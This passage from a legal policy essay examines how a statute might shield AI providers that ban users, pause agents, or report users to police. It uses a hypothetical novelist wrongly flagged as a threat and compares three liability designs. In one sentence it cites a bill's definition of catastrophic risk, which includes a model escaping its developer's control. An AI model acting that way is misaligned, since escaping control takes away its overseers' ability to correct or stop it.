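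A drafter could instead list the actions and set separate terms for each. For a referral, the statute might protect the provider only if a person made the decision, which would exclude a report that a model sends by itself. For an agent, it might protect a hold of up to 24 hours if the provider promptly asks the user about the problem. For a warning to another company, it might protect a factual statement about what the user did but not a label such as "dangerous". It could also protect only the company that runs an agent or its model for stopping that agent, so that a store couldn't use the law to block a rival's shopping assistant.

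### What the provider must have believed

Suppose a reviewer sincerely believes Martin's novel is a murder plan and calls the police after reading only three messages. A test of honest belief would protect the provider, while a test of reasonable belief probably wouldn't.

A third test is whether the provider was grossly negligent, which means it departed in an extreme way from ordinary care. The provider's lawyer would argue that reading three messages was poor work but not an extreme departure. Martin's lawyer would have a better case if the company made its reviewers clear a flag every ten seconds.

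A statute should define "good faith," because the term can refer to different tests. American judges applying Section 230 have mostly looked for honesty, while Cistulli uses the term to mean reasonable precautions.

Under a reasonableness test, a provider still faces some liability for acting wrongly, so its threshold for reporting falls less than it would under a test of honesty alone. The test suits a few hundred referrals better than tens of thousands of automated bans a day. For the bans, a court would have to judge the company's testing and appeals process rather than each decision.

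Providers can fairly object that, under a reasonableness test, a jury that already knows Martin was writing a novel may think the signs were obvious. A statute could reduce this hindsight problem by requiring courts to consider only what the reviewer knew or could easily have checked at the time.

### How early a judge can end the case

A rebuttable presumption is a compromise between immunity and an ordinary defense. Ball suggests it as a weaker version of his safe harbor, or as a rule for the largest harms, such as property damage above $500 million. He accepts that some companies might then decline to join. Citizen Portal reports that a witness told Ohio legislators a draft provision would create such a presumption for developers who complete verification.

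The statute could require the provider to give Martin a short file within, say, 30 days of being sued, so that he has the evidence he would need to rebut the presumption. The file would contain the provider's policy, the messages the reviewer opened, the report to the police and the reasons for making it. If the file showed a proper review, the judge could dismiss the case without further document requests.

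The company would write much of that file itself, which is a weakness. In the Verizon case, the vendor allegedly lied about having viewed an image. Automatic records of which messages a reviewer opened, and for how long, would be harder to falsify than a checkbox the reviewer ticks.

The statute should also say whether a provider can appeal immediately if the judge refuses to dismiss the case. The Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling on Section 230 shows that much of a protection's practical value can depend on this.

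### Victims, strangers and older defenses

A limited shield would bar only the user's claims over the protective action. It could add a sentence preserving the claims of anyone the user injures. Martin's supervisor would still have to prove that the provider owed him a duty, but the provider couldn't defeat his suit just by showing that it had closed the account.

If a hoaxer uses someone else's name and the provider then names that person, the statute needs to treat that person's claims separately. It could leave those claims unaffected, or protect the provider only if it had checked that the person controlled the account.

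A new shield with strict conditions can also fail because existing defenses are easier to use. The federal emergency exception, where it applies, already protects an honest report. Many states also give people who report suspected crimes to the police a qualified privilege against defamation claims, and carelessness alone often doesn't defeat it. A careless provider that failed the new law's conditions could rely on one of these protections instead. The RISE Act expressly preserves other immunities, and a drafter who copied that clause into a shield for referrals would make the shield's conditions close to optional.

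For the conditions to have any force, the statute would have to replace the older defenses for AI providers' referrals and let Martin sue a provider that doesn't meet the conditions. A state could change its own defamation law, but only Congress could take away a federal defense. Providers would resist losing protection they already have. They might accept the exchange if courts keep doubting that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, because the Act's emergency exception would then be of little use to them.

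### Conditions against overreach

A published policy would stop a company from deciding after the event what its rule had been. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* criticizes OpenAI for applying a referral threshold it had written itself, with little outside oversight. But if the law holds companies to whatever they publish, they have a reason to publish something vague. A statute can set minimum contents for the policy. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would do this for large developers' plans against catastrophic risks. It would also give a company 30 days to publish a justification for any major change. A referral policy could list the factors reviewers consider without revealing which exact words trigger a flag.

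Human review before a referral prevents unchecked reports, but the statute has to define review, or a company could have someone approve hundreds of flags an hour. California's AB 1988 has some usable wording. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill required "contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone" to identify a crisis. For a referral, the statute could require the reviewer to read the conversation around the flagged messages. In Martin's case that would take minutes, so even an urgent threat would rarely justify skipping it.

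A limit on disclosure stops a provider from sending the police a user's entire history because of a few messages, but sending too little can mislead the police. In both the Florida and the Brazilian case, the police file lacked the chatbot's replies. The provider should therefore have to send the messages that support its suspicion, the replies to them and any evidence it found against the suspicion, which for Martin would include the chapter headings.

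Notice and an appeal help users who would otherwise not be told about a mistake. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends deadlines for answering complaints, with human review of the most serious ones. A banned user can usually get notice immediately. If Martin were dangerous, telling him about a referral on the same day could warn him that the police were coming, so the law might delay that notice for 90 days and let a judge extend the delay. An appeal can't undo a police visit, but a successful one could require the provider to send the police a correction.

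Without records, nobody can check whether the provider met the other conditions. A log should show who reviewed the case, what they read and why they acted. Keeping the messages from every dismissed flag forever would create a large store of private conversations, so the provider could delete them after a few months and keep only the decision and its date.

An outside audit can catch a company whose review is only a formality, as it was at some of the Dutch hosts that Bits of Freedom tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, which would be a poor basis for taking away users' claims. An auditor of referrals should choose its own random sample, including flags that the company dismissed. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial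 ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs.

Auditors want legal protection too. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers broad immunity, except when their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. If a provider's shield depended on a certificate from such a verifier, Martin might be unable to sue the provider, because it had passed its audit, or the verifier, even if it had done the audit badly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have safe harbors that avoid this kind of gap.

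### When safety is a pretext

A provider might also cite safety when it has another motive. It could close the account of a researcher who just published an embarrassing flaw, or cut off a company that sells a competing product. A shield should not cover retaliation or anticompetitive blocking, and it should leave claims under civil rights laws intact. Discrimination is rarely evident from a single ban, so an auditor would also have to compare how often the software flags harmless messages in different languages or from different groups.

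Mixed motives are harder to deal with. A provider may sincerely believe that a rival is copying its model and also welcome the harm to a competitor. If the exclusion applies only when harming the rival was the sole purpose, almost any safety concern will defeat it, but if any competitive benefit is enough, the provider could lose protection for stopping real theft. A court could instead ask whether the provider would have banned a noncompeting customer for the same conduct. The provider should have to show that it would have, because it holds the records of how it treated other customers.

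The short file that the provider must hand over at the start should show whether other customers lost their accounts for the same conduct. That could also help prevent another suit that lasts as long as *Enigma* did.

### What happens when a provider breaks a condition

If any breach forfeits the shield, a company could lose its protection for a careful referral because it published its annual statistics a week late. But the conditions serve no purpose unless breaching them has some consequence.

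The RISE Act takes a middle course. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only if the delay causes the harm. If this rule applied to referrals, a provider would keep its immunity despite the late statistics, but not if it skipped a review that would have found Martin's chapter headings. The rule works badly for missing records, because Martin can't prove what an absent log would have shown. In that case, a court could presume that no proper review took place.

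### Giving back the account instead of paying damages

A legislature could also let banned users sue but limit what they can win. If a provider closed Martin's account by mistake, a court could order it to reopen the account and return his data, but could not award damages. Such an order would have helped the San Francisco father whom Google reported, because money could not easily replace his email and family photographs.

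Returning Martin's client ledgers is fairly safe even if he did threaten someone, provided the company withholds illegal or dangerous material. Reopening his account is riskier, because a judge who misreads the evidence could restore a dangerous person's access. Providers may also argue that the First Amendment protects their choice of whom to serve. A statute could therefore give every banned user a right to their data but reinstate only those who prove the ban was a mistake.

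Without damages, few lawyers would take such a case. The legislature could send these disputes to a small-claims court or make a provider that loses pay the user's legal fees. Reinstatement isn't enough for a startup that goes out of business while it waits for its account, or for a bakery whose flour never arrived. In a referral case there may be no account to restore, and restoring one wouldn't compensate Martin for the police search.

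### Federal drafts in late 2026

The federal drafts that became public between September and early December 2026 mostly concerned catastrophes, not individual threats. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of some unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

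The reported terms included nothing about protecting a provider that bans or reports a user. But one term, an override of state AI laws, could still affect victims. It might end the supervisor's claim if the final wording extended to ordinary state negligence law, but it would not if the wording covered only statutes written specifically for AI.

In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law would increase the cost to developers of failing to act, which would make it riskier to also pass a broad immunity for referrals.

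The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced in July, also concerns much larger events. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition also requires specific conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A shooting like the one at Tumbler Ridge would not qualify. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a House draft from June would have extended the liability protections for sharing information about cyber threats. Those protections don't cover threats to a person.

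### Three cases under three designs

The effect of these choices is easier to see in specific cases. Consider three possible laws:

- **Broad immunity** stops any claim arising from a protective action that the provider honestly believed was justified. A judge dismisses the suit at the start unless the complaint already contains specific evidence of bad faith.
- **A conditional defense** stops only the user's claims, and only if the provider's belief was reasonable and it met the conditions above. It replaces older defenses for referrals, gives the user a claim for losses from a careless one, and excludes bans of competitors.
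- **No shield** leaves US law as it is.

In the first case, Martin really is planning an attack. A reviewer reads the whole conversation and calls the police, who stop him outside the supervisor's workplace. He sues over the disclosure of his messages.

In the second, Martin is writing a novel. The reviewer reads three messages and reports him as a credible threat. Police search his home, two clients leave him, and he loses $30,000.

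In the third, a startup sells a bookkeeping assistant that runs on the provider's model and competes with the provider's own product. The provider closes the startup's account, citing a security risk that it knows doesn't exist. The startup loses $500,000 in sales before it can move to another model.

| Case (illustrative figures) | Broad immunity | Conditional defense | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
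| Correct referral | The provider pays a small legal bill | The provider pays to produce its file and defend a short case | The provider pays for a longer case, which it probably wins |
| Careless false referral, $30,000 loss | Martin | The provider | Probably Martin, if an older defense protects honest reports |
| Ban of a competitor, $500,000 loss | The startup, unless it already has evidence of the pretext | The provider, if the startup proves the pretext | The provider, if the startup proves the pretext |

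If the referral is correct, Martin is unlikely to win under any of the three laws, so the choice among them changes only how much the provider spends on lawyers. That could matter to a small company.

The startup does worst under broad immunity because the judge would dismiss its suit before it could ask for the provider's internal messages. Those messages probably contain the evidence that the provider invented the security risk. Without immunity, the startup could get them, and California's rule on willful injury might also make any cap on damages in its contract unenforceable.

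The conditional defense differs from current law in how it treats careless referrals. Martin would probably bear his own loss today, so a well-drafted shield could leave him better off than no shield. The provider would pay for its careless mistakes, and in exchange it would get quick dismissals and clear rules for mistakes it made despite taking care. If 5% of 200 referrals in a quarter were careless and each cost an innocent person $30,000, a provider of OpenAI's size would owe $300,000. It could easily afford that, but a startup might need insurance against even one such claim.
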